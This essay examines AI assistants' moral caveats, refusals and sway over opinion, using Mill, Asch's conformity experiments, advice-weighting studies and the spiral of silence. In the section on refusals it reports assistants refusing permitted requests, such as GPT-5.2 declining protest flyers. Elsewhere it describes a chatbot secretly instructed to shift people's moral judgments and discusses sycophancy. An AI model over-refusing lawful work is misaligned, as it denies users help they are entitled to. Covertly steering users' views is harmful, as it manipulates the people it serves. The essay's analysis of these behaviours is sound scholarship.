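In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a tobacco company. A reply that begins with ethical questions for the user to consider breaks the rules because it demands a moral justification for a lawful business. Under the Spec, if a request has an innocent reading, the assistant should assume that reading and not judge the user. For example, if someone types "legal insider trading", it should explain the lawful kind without lecturing the user on the ethics of the unlawful kind.

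The Model Spec also says that if a country's law forces the assistant to leave something out, the assistant must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits. The notes mention no change to the rule on judging users, though they mention some small unspecified edits.

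AI assistants don't always follow such rules. The same document allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience, which usually covers protest flyers, but GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems.

Other companies' published policies focus on what users may ask for, and many are vague. Of the eight companies that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined, only xAI had no policy on hate speech. DeepSeek prohibits content that is "offensive" or "vulgar". A rule like this depends heavily on prevailing opinion, because what counts as offensive is largely what most people take offence at. An assistant trained on it could treat the vet's post as offensive in a dairy-farming country and harmless elsewhere.

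### Whether caveats persuade or provoke

A moral caveat might nudge people towards the accepted view, or it might annoy them into holding their own more firmly. Psychologists call the second response reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. There is little experimental evidence on moral caveats from AI assistants, and it does not settle which effect is stronger.

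Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied something fairly close. They asked 158 people to imagine themselves in situations such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected the plan. For some participants it was blunt ("You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese"), while for others it respected their choice and suggested an alternative. A third group got a version full of hesitations and slips. On a scale from 1 to 7, the blunt and polite versions compared as follows:

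| Average rating | Blunt correction | Polite suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 |

People resisted the blunt chatbot more and were less persuaded by it, but even the blunt chatbot made them only mildly angry. Everyone received a correction, so the experiment can't show whether a caveat has more effect than no caveat. The situations concerned meals, money, sleep, travel, water and civic duties, and nobody received a moral comment on an opinion.

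If the result did carry over to opinions, it would be a problem for the usual advice to developers. An assistant that lectured the vet about farmers' livelihoods might make him more determined, while a courteous remark to the same effect would feel less like pressure and persuade him more. A developer that removed the lecture but kept the courteous remark would therefore make the assistant more pleasant to use, but would also make its disapproval more persuasive.

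Mill also expected moral pressure to backfire on people with vigorous, independent characters. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* he writes that they "will infallibly rebel against the yoke", and his example is the fashion for coarseness under Charles II that followed the strictness of the Puritans. A more timid person who was already unsure about entering a convent might give in to the pressure.

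### Mill's test for a penalty

In the same chapter, Mill argues that people may freely show disapproval of conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, but may not punish it. They may think less of that person, keep out of his way, warn their friends about him and prefer others when doing favours. Mill admits that these responses can amount to very severe penalties, but he accepts them if they are "the natural and, as it were, the spontaneous consequences of the faults themselves". They become wrong when people set out to punish him, so people may avoid him, for example, but not "parade the avoidance".

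Moral caveats pass this test easily. Mill says that people may offer someone advice and exhortation, and even force it on his attention, as long as he remains the final judge. He regretted that politeness kept people from telling each other their faults more often. OpenAI's rule about the tobacco company requires more reticence than Mill would have wanted.

Refusals are harder to classify. A neighbour who avoids the vet is choosing whom to spend time with. An assistant's refusal is hardly spontaneous, because it comes from training and rules that a company settled in advance. But companies usually want to prevent harm, lawsuits or embarrassment, not to punish anybody. Such refusals therefore fit neither side of Mill's distinction between natural consequences and deliberate punishment.

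Mill offers a stricter and more helpful test when he says a person should suffer only the inconveniences "strictly inseparable from the unfavourable judgment of others". A refusal is easy to separate from disapproval, because a printer can despise a pamphlet and still print it. Mill also says people are free to withhold favours, except those that would help a person improve. Helping the woman of 25 think through the case for religious life is arguably a favour of that kind. An assistant that refused because most people disapprove of convents would therefore fail the test.

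An assistant that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is a different case, because Mill allows both law and opinion to restrain people from harming others. The vet's post concerns the public, so the test for private conduct doesn't strictly apply to it, but in his second chapter Mill defends at length the freedom to argue such questions.

### Stephen's objection

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer and later a judge, attacked Mill's argument. According to The Great Thinkers' *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity by James Fitzjames Stephen*, he particularly opposed the idea that social pressure threatens liberty as much as law does. He believed that social order depends on the restraints of morality, law and religion, all of which need people to apply them. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* traces this belief to Thomas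 Hobbes.

This leads easily to the view that disapproval is part of other people's freedom. If the vet publishes his post and farmers take their cattle to another practice, they are acting on their own opinions and spending their own money. Telling them to stop would protect the vet's liberty by reducing theirs. A company whose staff find a request repugnant could likewise claim the freedom not to help with it.

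Mill can accept most of this. Under his test, each farmer may think the vet a fool, tell him so and hire someone else, but the farmers may not join together to ruin him as a warning to others. In Mill's words, people may act on a bad opinion of someone "not to the oppression of his individuality, but in the exercise of ours". This reply works in principle but is hard to apply, because the vet loses the same clients either way and an outsider can't easily tell fifty separate decisions from a boycott. Stephen's objection is strong against anyone who calls all disapproval oppressive, but Mill didn't, so it is much weaker against him.

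The Spectator drew the line differently in its June 1873 review of Stephen's book. It held that an action is free if it comes from deliberate and rational thought, and rejected the view that people act freely from hope but not from fear. A faint fear that someone has long considered interferes with freedom far less than a sudden, violent one. On this view, a caveat that the vet can reread and argue with does little harm to his freedom, even if it worries him.

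### One system and millions of users

Stephen's objection is most convincing when many people disapprove separately. A vet whom one farmer avoids may find another who doesn't care, or who quietly agrees with him. But a single company's refusal reaches every user who sends the same request, so it has much the same effect as a boycott without anyone having to organise one. Mill's chapter rejects the idea that public opinion should "organise a powerful police" against private vices. A uniform refusal could partly police them even if nobody intends it to, so it is more useful to ask whether the person can get the same help elsewhere than to ask what the company intended.

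At present, a user whom one assistant turns away can often try another, since the refusal rates in the Oversight Board's figures range from 0% to 59%. Refusals are therefore easier to avoid than a framing that many assistants share. Switching is harder for people who use a model inside someone else's product, such as a tool their employer bought, because they may not know which model it contains and usually can't change it.

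A company can also drop a refusal much faster than a town can change its manners. In the tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Anthropic's refusal rate fell from 64% to 27% in about a year and a half. It could rise just as quickly, and millions of people would then face the new refusals at once.

Caveats raise a different problem at this scale. If the woman of 25, her parents and her friends all get the same gentle caution about the convent, they will all have the same worry when they meet to discuss her decision, and each may take the others' agreement as a sign that the worry is well founded.

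## Why people yield to a machine's judgment

When several people share a worry, each has some reason to take it seriously. But agreement can also lead people to deny what they can plainly see, as the best-known conformity experiments showed in the 1950s. People also yield to machines, though apparently less because they fear disapproval than because they believe the machine is more likely to be right.

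### Asch's lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment on groups of seven to nine male college students. He showed them one card with a single line and another with three lines, and asked each student to say aloud which of the three matched the single line. The wrong lines were at least three-quarters of an inch too long or too short. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard almost everyone else answer first.

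On those 12 rounds, 36.8% of participants' answers were wrong. Students who judged the lines without a group made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

It is easy to misread this as saying that about a third of people conformed, but the figure is a share of answers. Asch's fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), shows how the errors were spread among the 123 participants:

| Errors out of 12 | Participants |
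|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 |
| 4 to 7 | 24 |
| 8 to 11 | 29 |
| 12 | 6 |

Although 76% of participants gave in at least once, only 5% gave in every time, and the median participant did so three times. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were correct, so the results can be quoted selectively to show either that people conform or that they think independently.

A majority of three had about as much effect as a larger one. People gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three and 31.2% with 15.

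Unanimity mattered much more. Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answers. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch had the dissenter choose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice, so some of the majority's power evidently came from the participant being alone in disagreeing.

Asch also tried withdrawing the ally's support after six rounds. When the ally began agreeing with the majority, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. When he left the room, supposedly to keep an appointment with the dean, participants' errors rose less than when he switched sides.

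The vet with doubts about dairy farming is in much the same position as Asch's participant. An assistant that took his doubts seriously could be his ally, although, like the student who left to see the dean, it would be absent when he faced the farmers. If the assistant sides with the majority by default, he loses that possible ally and has one more voice against him. Asch's figures suggest that the extra voice matters less than the lost ally, since it adds little to a majority that is already large.

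### Information and approval

Participants gave Asch different reasons for yielding. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". Others thought disagreeing with everyone revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide.

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that roughly fit these reasons. People go along with others either because they think the others know better, which is informational conformity, or to be accepted or avoid disapproval, which is normative conformity. A person can do both at once, as Asch's participants probably often did.

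An assistant could easily produce informational conformity, because it knows more than its user about most subjects and answers with confidence. It should be less likely to produce normative conformity, since users have little to fear from its disapproval. But people often unthinkingly apply social habits to computers, so they might still feel a little uncomfortable disagreeing with one.

Before language models became common, researchers used robots to test whether people yield to a machine's judgment, with mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes one team that repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, and another that used a different set-up and did find it. In a third study, children conformed to robots while adults tended to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reviews similar work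 and finds that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks. When the answer is uncertain, as in judging someone's emotions, informational conformity to robots is stronger. This makes sense if people turn to the machine for information.

Sasaki and Inaba's own experiment suggests that social feeling also plays some part. They had a chatbot encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For most participants, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined the conversation, and the first chatbot tried to persuade it too. Participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu accepted the advice, and most of all when Yuu had also chatted with them beforehand about everyday habits such as sleep. The persuasion worked less well when Yuu kept resisting. A friendly chat about sleep gives people no information about nutrition, so it is hard to explain its effect by information alone.

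### How much weight people give advice

Asch's participants could only agree with the majority or not. Research on advice usually measures smaller movements. A participant makes an estimate, hears someone else's and may then revise the first one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

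Suppose the vet guesses that a cow calls for her calf for 40 hours after a farmer separates them. An assistant tells him 80 hours, and he settles on 56. (These figures are invented.) His weight on advice is

$$\frac{56-40}{80-40}=\frac{16}{40}=0.4$$

A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and 1 means that he adopted it completely.

Whether 0.4 is too much depends on how good the assistant is. If his errors and the assistant's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

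$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{vet}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{vet}}^2+\sigma_{\text{assistant}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ (sigma) is the typical size of that party's error. If they are equally good, the right weight is 0.5 and he should have said 60. If the assistant's typical error is half the size of his, the weight rises to 0.8 and he should have said 72. So the vet may have been too stubborn.

People often give advice less weight than their own initial judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 37% of the way towards advice when they had no particular reason to think the adviser good or bad. The figure fell to 32% when the adviser was described in ways that suggested poor advice, and rose to 48% when the description suggested good advice. These averages cover advice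 in general, so they are a baseline for AI advice rather than a measurement of it.

Early research produced conflicting results on whether people trust machines more or less than they trust other people. According to a review in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some experiments found "algorithm aversion", where people trusted computers less than was rational, and others found "algorithm appreciation", where people trusted computers too much.

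Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined studies of whether people accept AI and found a small reluctance that has been shrinking. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it. The distinction is useful because someone could think that machines should not give moral advice and still take it when faced with a hard choice.

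Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared the two kinds of adviser directly. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether, on average, they looked more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both where that answer really came from and what they told participants about it. When the two answers differed, participants switched this often:

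| Real source of the answer | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| Person | 32% | 11% |

The stated source of an answer affected participants much more than its actual source. They were nearly three times as likely to adopt a human answer when the researchers said it came from an AI. The AI's performance gave little reason for this trust. It was trained on people's answers and was right 66% of the time in tests, compared with 63% for the people. It had also turned their slight tendency to see sadness into a strong one. This AI was a simple image classifier that gave no reasons, so the result mainly shows how much people will trust the label "AI".

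### Conformity, deference and persuasion

The formula shows how far the vet moved, but not why. He might have conformed, assuming that whatever an assistant says is probably right. He might have deferred for a good reason, such as having often checked its answers about cattle and found them accurate. Or the assistant might have persuaded him by describing studies he found convincing.

Informational conformity and justified deference are hard for an observer to distinguish, since in both cases a person treats someone else's opinion as evidence. They differ in whether the person has good grounds for trusting that source on that question. A persuaded person, by contrast, accepts the opinion because of the reasons for it, and could give those reasons to somebody else without mentioning the source.

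Mill's complaint about the social tyranny of public opinion applies directly to normative conformity, the kind that the farmers' disapproval produces. He did not object to persuasion, and wanted more of it. If people yield to an assistant without good grounds and without weighing its reasons, its influence is closer to that of custom than to persuasion.

An experiment with the right comparison can help separate these explanations. A person who agrees in public but disagrees in private is probably conforming to avoid disapproval. If removing the reasons from advice doesn't change its effect, the reasons weren't what persuaded people. If people defer sensibly, they should trust an accurate adviser more than an inaccurate one. This last test is hard to apply to moral advice because there is usually no agreed answer to check the adviser's record against.

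### In public and in private

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) makes the first kind of comparison, between public and private answers. The researchers, from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people in Moscow 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six other people who were secretly following a script. On 12 of the dilemmas, all six gave the same answer, which was meant to go against ordinary moral opinion. Two more groups heard a single "AI" give such answers, one group with no explanation and the other with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The "AI" was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice, played by a hidden assistant. A control group answered without any influence.

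In the paper's main result, an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, while an AI that gave none influenced them less. This is hard to accept because the paper measures conformity inconsistently. In one place, it defines conformity as the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant gave the scripted answer. In another, it uses the average distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers, and counts a smaller distance as more conformity. But the predicted answers came from the control group, whom nobody had influenced, so a smaller distance should mean less conformity.

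The published averages are 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without. They must be distances, because a share can't be greater than 1. If the definition is correct as written, the ranking is reversed, and the AI without reasons moved people most. But the researchers may have described their calculation badly. It is also hard to see how choices between two options could be more than 1 apart on average. The paper is inconsistent about the script too, describing the scripted answers as based on duty but later saying that the AI's reasoning moved people towards weighing consequences.

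Another finding, which doesn't depend on the index, comes from comparing the answers participants said aloud with those they then entered on an individual form. The two differed 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% when the AI gave reasons, and 0.8% when it didn't. This is strong evidence of normative conformity in front of people and very little of it in front of a machine. One participant explained, "Besides, what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

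The people who faced the human majority had kept their own opinions, like the Americans who confided in Tocqueville and then went on speaking differently in public. The AI's effect on those who heard it is less clear. Their spoken and written answers may have matched because the AI had changed their minds, as Venerina and colleagues believe happened when it gave reasons, or because it had hardly affected them. Only a reliable measure of conformity could show which explanation is right.

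### When machines agree with one another

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether several AIs could sway people as Asch's majority did. Their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions about strangers from short profiles. Depending on their group, they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. After each prediction, they read advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer.

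With five AIs, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer this often:

| AIs against the participant | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four of five | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three of five | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting AI clearly reduced how often participants switched their answers on reoffending and dating. The smaller drop on income could have been chance. Every question had only two possible answers, so an AI that disagreed with the majority necessarily agreed with a participant who also disagreed with it. The dissenting AI was therefore an ally like the one in Asch's experiments, though it had a weaker effect than Asch's ally, who cut errors to a quarter.

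There is a good reason why it might have been weaker. In Asch's experiment people could see the right answer, so any pull from the majority was a pull towards error. Here the AIs were right 70% of the time and participants, on their own, about 64% of the time, so agreement among AIs was useful evidence. If each AI made its mistakes independently, the odds that the majority was right would be

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5\approx 69 \text{ to } 1$$

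when all five agreed. With one dissenter the exponent falls to 3, because the dissenter cancels out one of the four, and the odds are about 13 to 1. With two dissenters they are 2.3 to 1. A participant's own record of 64% gives odds of only about 1.8 to 1 the other way, so a perfect calculator would have switched every time.

However, the AIs' mistakes probably weren't independent. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers had trained them all on the same 500 cases. GPT-4o only put their reasons into plain language. AIs with the same training are likely to make some of the same mistakes, in which case agreement among five of them justifies odds much lower than 69 to 1. The same caution applies when several companies' assistants agree on a moral question, because Parikh's one-word census suggests that their shared training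 can produce the same answer many times over.

The researchers also let the cases determine when the AIs disagreed, instead of assigning disagreement at random. The AIs presumably agreed more often on easy cases, so a participant who disagreed with all five may have misjudged an easy one and seen the mistake on a second look. The drop with one dissenter is therefore weaker evidence than Asch's, because Asch controlled when his dissenter spoke.

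Tsuchiya and Baba think that participants were partly counting votes and partly conforming. The evidence for social pressure is weak. Participants rated how pushy the AIs had felt on a scale from 0 to 6, and each group's average was between about 1 and 1.6. Participants who felt more pressure switched significantly more in only two of the twelve groups, which could be chance. In one of those two groups the AIs had human faces, names and a conversational style, but across the experiment these features had no measurable effect on how often people followed the AIs.

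People may respond differently to AIs on matters of opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier experiment on social issues in which people didn't treat agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability, but several AI characters could still influence their views through a sense of belonging. If that result holds up, a panel of assistants could put some social pressure on the vet about milk, even though a single assistant would not. The result also means we can't assume that the Tokyo figures, which come from questions with checkable answers, apply to moral questions.

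### With and without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether moral advice influences people more when it includes reasons. In May 2023 the researchers asked 1,269 people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone stops it by pushing a stranger off a bridge, which will kill the stranger. Before answering, each person read a short transcript in which an adviser said that it was or wasn't right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers removed the adviser's argument from some transcripts but kept the recommendation. They told some people that the adviser was ChatGPT and others that it was a "moral advisor".

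These were the shares who then thought it right to push the stranger:

| Adviser and form of advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a very large effect. Neither the argument nor the advice's attribution to ChatGPT made a significant difference.

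People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 compared with 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed ChatGPT's argued advice also found it more plausible than others found the same words from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and find justifications for the advice afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the ratings and didn't test it directly.

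Every participant in the experiment received advice, so it can't show how many people each recommendation swayed. In other surveys, most people oppose pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice in favour had more effect than the advice against. Some participants may also have taken the transcript as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Few people have a settled view on this dilemma, whereas the vet has been thinking about calves for some time, so a bare recommendation would probably sway him less and a good argument might sway him more.

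This result conflicts with the Moscow finding that reasons made the AI more influential. Krügel and colleagues' study deserves more trust on this point because it was much larger and counted answers unambiguously. Its ChatGPT answers are very old, collected in December 2022, and the researchers report that ChatGPT later learned to recognise this dilemma and stopped taking sides on it. But they were studying how people respond to advice, and a newer model would not necessarily change that.

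This deference is hard to justify. ChatGPT had recommended opposite courses when the wording of the question changed, so its advice didn't reflect a consistent judgment. Participants couldn't have known this from a single transcript, but they also had no evidence that ChatGPT was a good judge.

The result weakens the defence that an assistant is only persuading people when it gives reasons for its view. If people would have followed the view without the reasons, giving them doesn't prove that the reasons persuaded anyone. The same is true of the human-sounding adviser, so this is a weakness in people rather than in machines. A priest or an aunt with a firm opinion could exploit it just as well, but not with millions of people.

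### After the adviser has gone

Someone who agrees only to avoid trouble can return to their own opinion as soon as they are alone. Two experiments tested whether a machine's influence continued when it wasn't giving its view.

Glickman and Sharot had participants judge each set of faces before seeing the AI's answer. At first, participants called about half of the sets sad, which was the correct proportion. By the last of six blocks of trials with the biased AI, they called 61% sad. People who knew they were working with human partners showed no such change. Participants who worked with the AI had learned its bias, which is different from giving in to it case by case.

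In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Practice with a biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and practice with an accurate one made them more accurate. After adjusting for differences in scale, the two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Similarly, all of Asch's participants who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

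Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether talking to a chatbot has a lasting effect on moral opinion. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight acts were, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating an act, each participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Half the conversations were about the act, and for these the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to get participants to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below it. The other conversations were about harmless subjects, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

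| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Harmless subject (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The group for strictness is smaller because many participants never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to raise.

Chance could produce some of this pattern. A person who rates an act unusually high one day will probably rate it lower another day, and vice versa. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a serious problem here because the chatbot always pushed the rating in the direction chance would also have moved it.

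Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by examining high and low ratings separately for acts that participants hadn't discussed. These ratings had not changed significantly right after the conversations, so the chatbot's immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly while those of discussed acts held steady, which narrowed the gap between them. Teng and colleagues say that the chatbot's effect grew stronger with time, but the small further shifts in the discussed acts were not significant, and the comparison with undiscussed acts suggests that some of the lasting change was regression.

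The paper's claim about "moral values" is also too strong. Participants also rated how severely each person should be punished, and the chatbot swayed these ratings much less reliably. A student who now finds the teacher's behaviour a little less immoral, but would punish it about as much as before, has changed only an opinion about one case. Participants found both kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they didn't notice the manipulation. But people can find someone likeable and convincing while knowing what that person wants.

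Still, the effect that lasted two weeks is unlikely to have been simple compliance, since participants gave their final ratings online, long after talking to the chatbot. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity to others' opinions faded within three days. Persuasion by argument would explain why this effect lasted longer. So would people's apparent tendency to adopt views they have helped to express, since this chatbot kept asking participants to put their reasons into words. The same tendency may explain the results of the autocomplete experiments.

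The control conversations can't separate these explanations, or even show that the chatbot's instructions mattered. Thinking aloud for five minutes about a teacher with a ruler might moderate someone's judgment, whoever was listening. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third kind of conversation, in which an ordinary chatbot discussed the same act without trying to change the person's rating.

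Such a chatbot would also be closer to the assistant the vet uses. Nobody has told that assistant to change his mind, and he can question it for as long and as often as he likes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that a long conversation gives a person more chances to notice that an adviser is unreliable, but also gives the adviser more chances to win them over with rhetoric. According to the paper, researchers don't yet know how people adjust their trust over repeated conversations of this kind.

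## From single conversations to public opinion, compared with broadcast media

If an assistant talks the vet out of his doubts about dairy farming, one man has changed his mind. Public opinion changes when many people move in the same direction, or when those who still have doubts stop voicing them. Radio and television could cause both, and they are the closest precedent for a few companies whose assistants answer hundreds of millions of people.

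### How broadcasting shows people which views are safe

Suppose the evening news covers a protest at a dairy farm and calls the protesters extremists. The vet learns how the news describes people who share his doubts. He also knows that the farmers heard the same description and will expect him to have heard it. The next morning he has good reason to keep quiet, even if the report didn't change his mind.

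Philosophers call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sending each household a private letter with the same words would create much less common knowledge, because nobody could be sure who else had read theirs.

Common knowledge forms more easily when there are few channels. In the 1960s, most Americans who watched television news watched one of three networks, which sought the broadest possible audience and relied heavily on officials and accredited experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes Burn-Murdoch as saying that high barriers to entry gave elites and experts a monopoly on radio and television. A reader of the blog objects that American radio was cheap enough to serve minority tastes, whereas in Britain only the BBC could legally run a station until the 1970s. If he is right, the small number of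 broadcasters contributed more to the pressure to conform than the technology of broadcasting did.

### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), explained how people's guesses about one another can turn an opinion into the prevailing one. She assumed that people fear isolation and keep estimating which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their view is gaining speak up, while those who think theirs is losing say less. Everyone then hears more of the louder side, so their next estimate favors it even more, and more people fall silent. She found the same process in Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution. Believers in eighteenth-century France thought they were alone, and joined the irreligious crowd because they were "more frightened of isolation than of committing an error".

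To test the theory, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey began discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972, among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, she compared those who welcomed the prospect with those who thought it a danger. The first group was smaller, but 53% of its members would have liked to discuss the subject, compared with 28% of the second group. The gap remained among people interested in politics (67% and 43%) and among those with little or no interest (34% and 16%). However, she did not separate the two groups by age. Young people were more willing to discuss controversial subjects in general, and if they were also keener on socialism, age could explain part of the difference.

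Noelle-Neumann thought people respond most to where they expect opinion to go. In January 1971, supporters and opponents of recognising East Germany were about equal in number, and roughly half of each group believed their side had the majority. But 70% of supporters expected opinion to move their way within a year, compared with only 29% of opponents. About two years later, the two German states signed a treaty.

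Two of her 12 topics did not fit the pattern. Opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and admirers of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were at least as willing to talk as the majority, even though they were losing minorities. She suggested that a long struggle can leave a "hard core" of people who refuse to conform or even to keep quiet.

Later research found that the effect is real but usually small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and expressing it. Perceived support therefore accounts for about 1% (the correlation squared) of the variation in how readily people speak. The correlation was no weaker online. It was much stronger, at 0.34 (about 12% of the variation), when people talked to family, friends or neighbours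 about issues they meet in their own lives, such as milk in a dairy town.

People seem to withhold opinions they think are unpopular even when they feel anonymous. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) collected 439 responses from members of 12 communities on Reddit, where people feel more anonymous than on most social media. Members were less likely to share an opinion if they thought they were in the minority, and more likely to share a minority opinion if they thought the community was diverse.

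The spiral of silence develops over time, but most of this research measures it at only one point. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes points out that few studies had tested how the process develops. He used a survey that asked people about unemployment three times, and his findings supported the theory's account of change.

Noelle-Neumann blamed the mass media for much of the process. She argued that people depend on the media almost entirely for their sense of what others outside their own circle think. If she was right, it matters a lot whether they now get that sense from an assistant.

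### What changes when the message is private

The vet reads in an assistant's answer that some people object to dairy farming altogether. Thousands of others may have read nearly the same sentence that week, but he doesn't know that, and no farmer expects him to have read it. He therefore learns much less from the answer than he would from a news bulletin about what he can safely say in town. This helps dissenters, and it should weaken the spiral somewhat if people move from television to assistants.

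The answer still gives him some idea of how opinion is divided. The phrase "some people object" suggests that few do, and its place near the end suggests that their objection is unimportant. If he asks how many people agree with him, an accurate figure might show that more people do than he thought. A news bulletin rarely includes such a figure, and he can't ask for one.

A shared source is harder to notice when people consult it privately. Assistants word their answers a little differently each time, and few people mention that they asked one. If a vet's wife, sister and business partner all repeat what an assistant told them, he will probably count one opinion as three. People who saw the same news bulletin usually know that they are repeating it, and can discount one another's agreement.

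Critics face a similar difficulty, and a slant that would cause a scandal on the evening news could go unnoticed for months in an assistant. A broadcast is public, so a rival party can record it, quote the offending sentence and complain to a regulator. Nobody else sees the vet's conversation, so outsiders have to send their own test questions, as the Oversight Board's researchers did. The answers can change with the wording, the version of the model and what the user said earlier.

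### How fast shared answers could narrow opinion

A little algebra shows what repeated private answers could do to a whole population. Put each person's opinion, $x$, on a scale from 0 (dairy farming is wrong) to 100 (there is nothing wrong with it). In each round, the person asks an assistant and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards its answer, $m$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,x+w\,m$$

A second person, whose opinion is $y$, gets the same answer. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the new gap between them:

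$$x_{\text{new}}-y_{\text{new}}=(1-w)(x-y)$$

The answer $m$ no longer appears, so opinions draw together at the same rate whether the assistant's answer is extreme or moderate, as long as everyone hears the same one. With $w=0.05$, the spread of opinion after 20 rounds is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its initial value.

Suppose the vet starts at 20, a farmer starts at 90 and the assistant's default is 80. After 20 rounds the vet is at about 58 and the farmer at about 84. The vet went from opposing dairy farming to mildly approving of it, while the farmer hardly moved because his opinion was already close to the default. A shared default near majority opinion narrows the gap mostly by moving dissenters.

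None of this happens if the assistant simply echoes each user. Then $m$ equals $x$, and nobody moves. Sycophancy can therefore work against convergence, by an amount that depends on how far the assistant bends:

| What the assistant tells each user | Spread after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| The same answer as everyone else | 36% |
| Something halfway between that answer and the user's own opinion | 60% |
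| The user's own opinion | 100% |
| The user's own opinion, half as far again from the centre | 164% |

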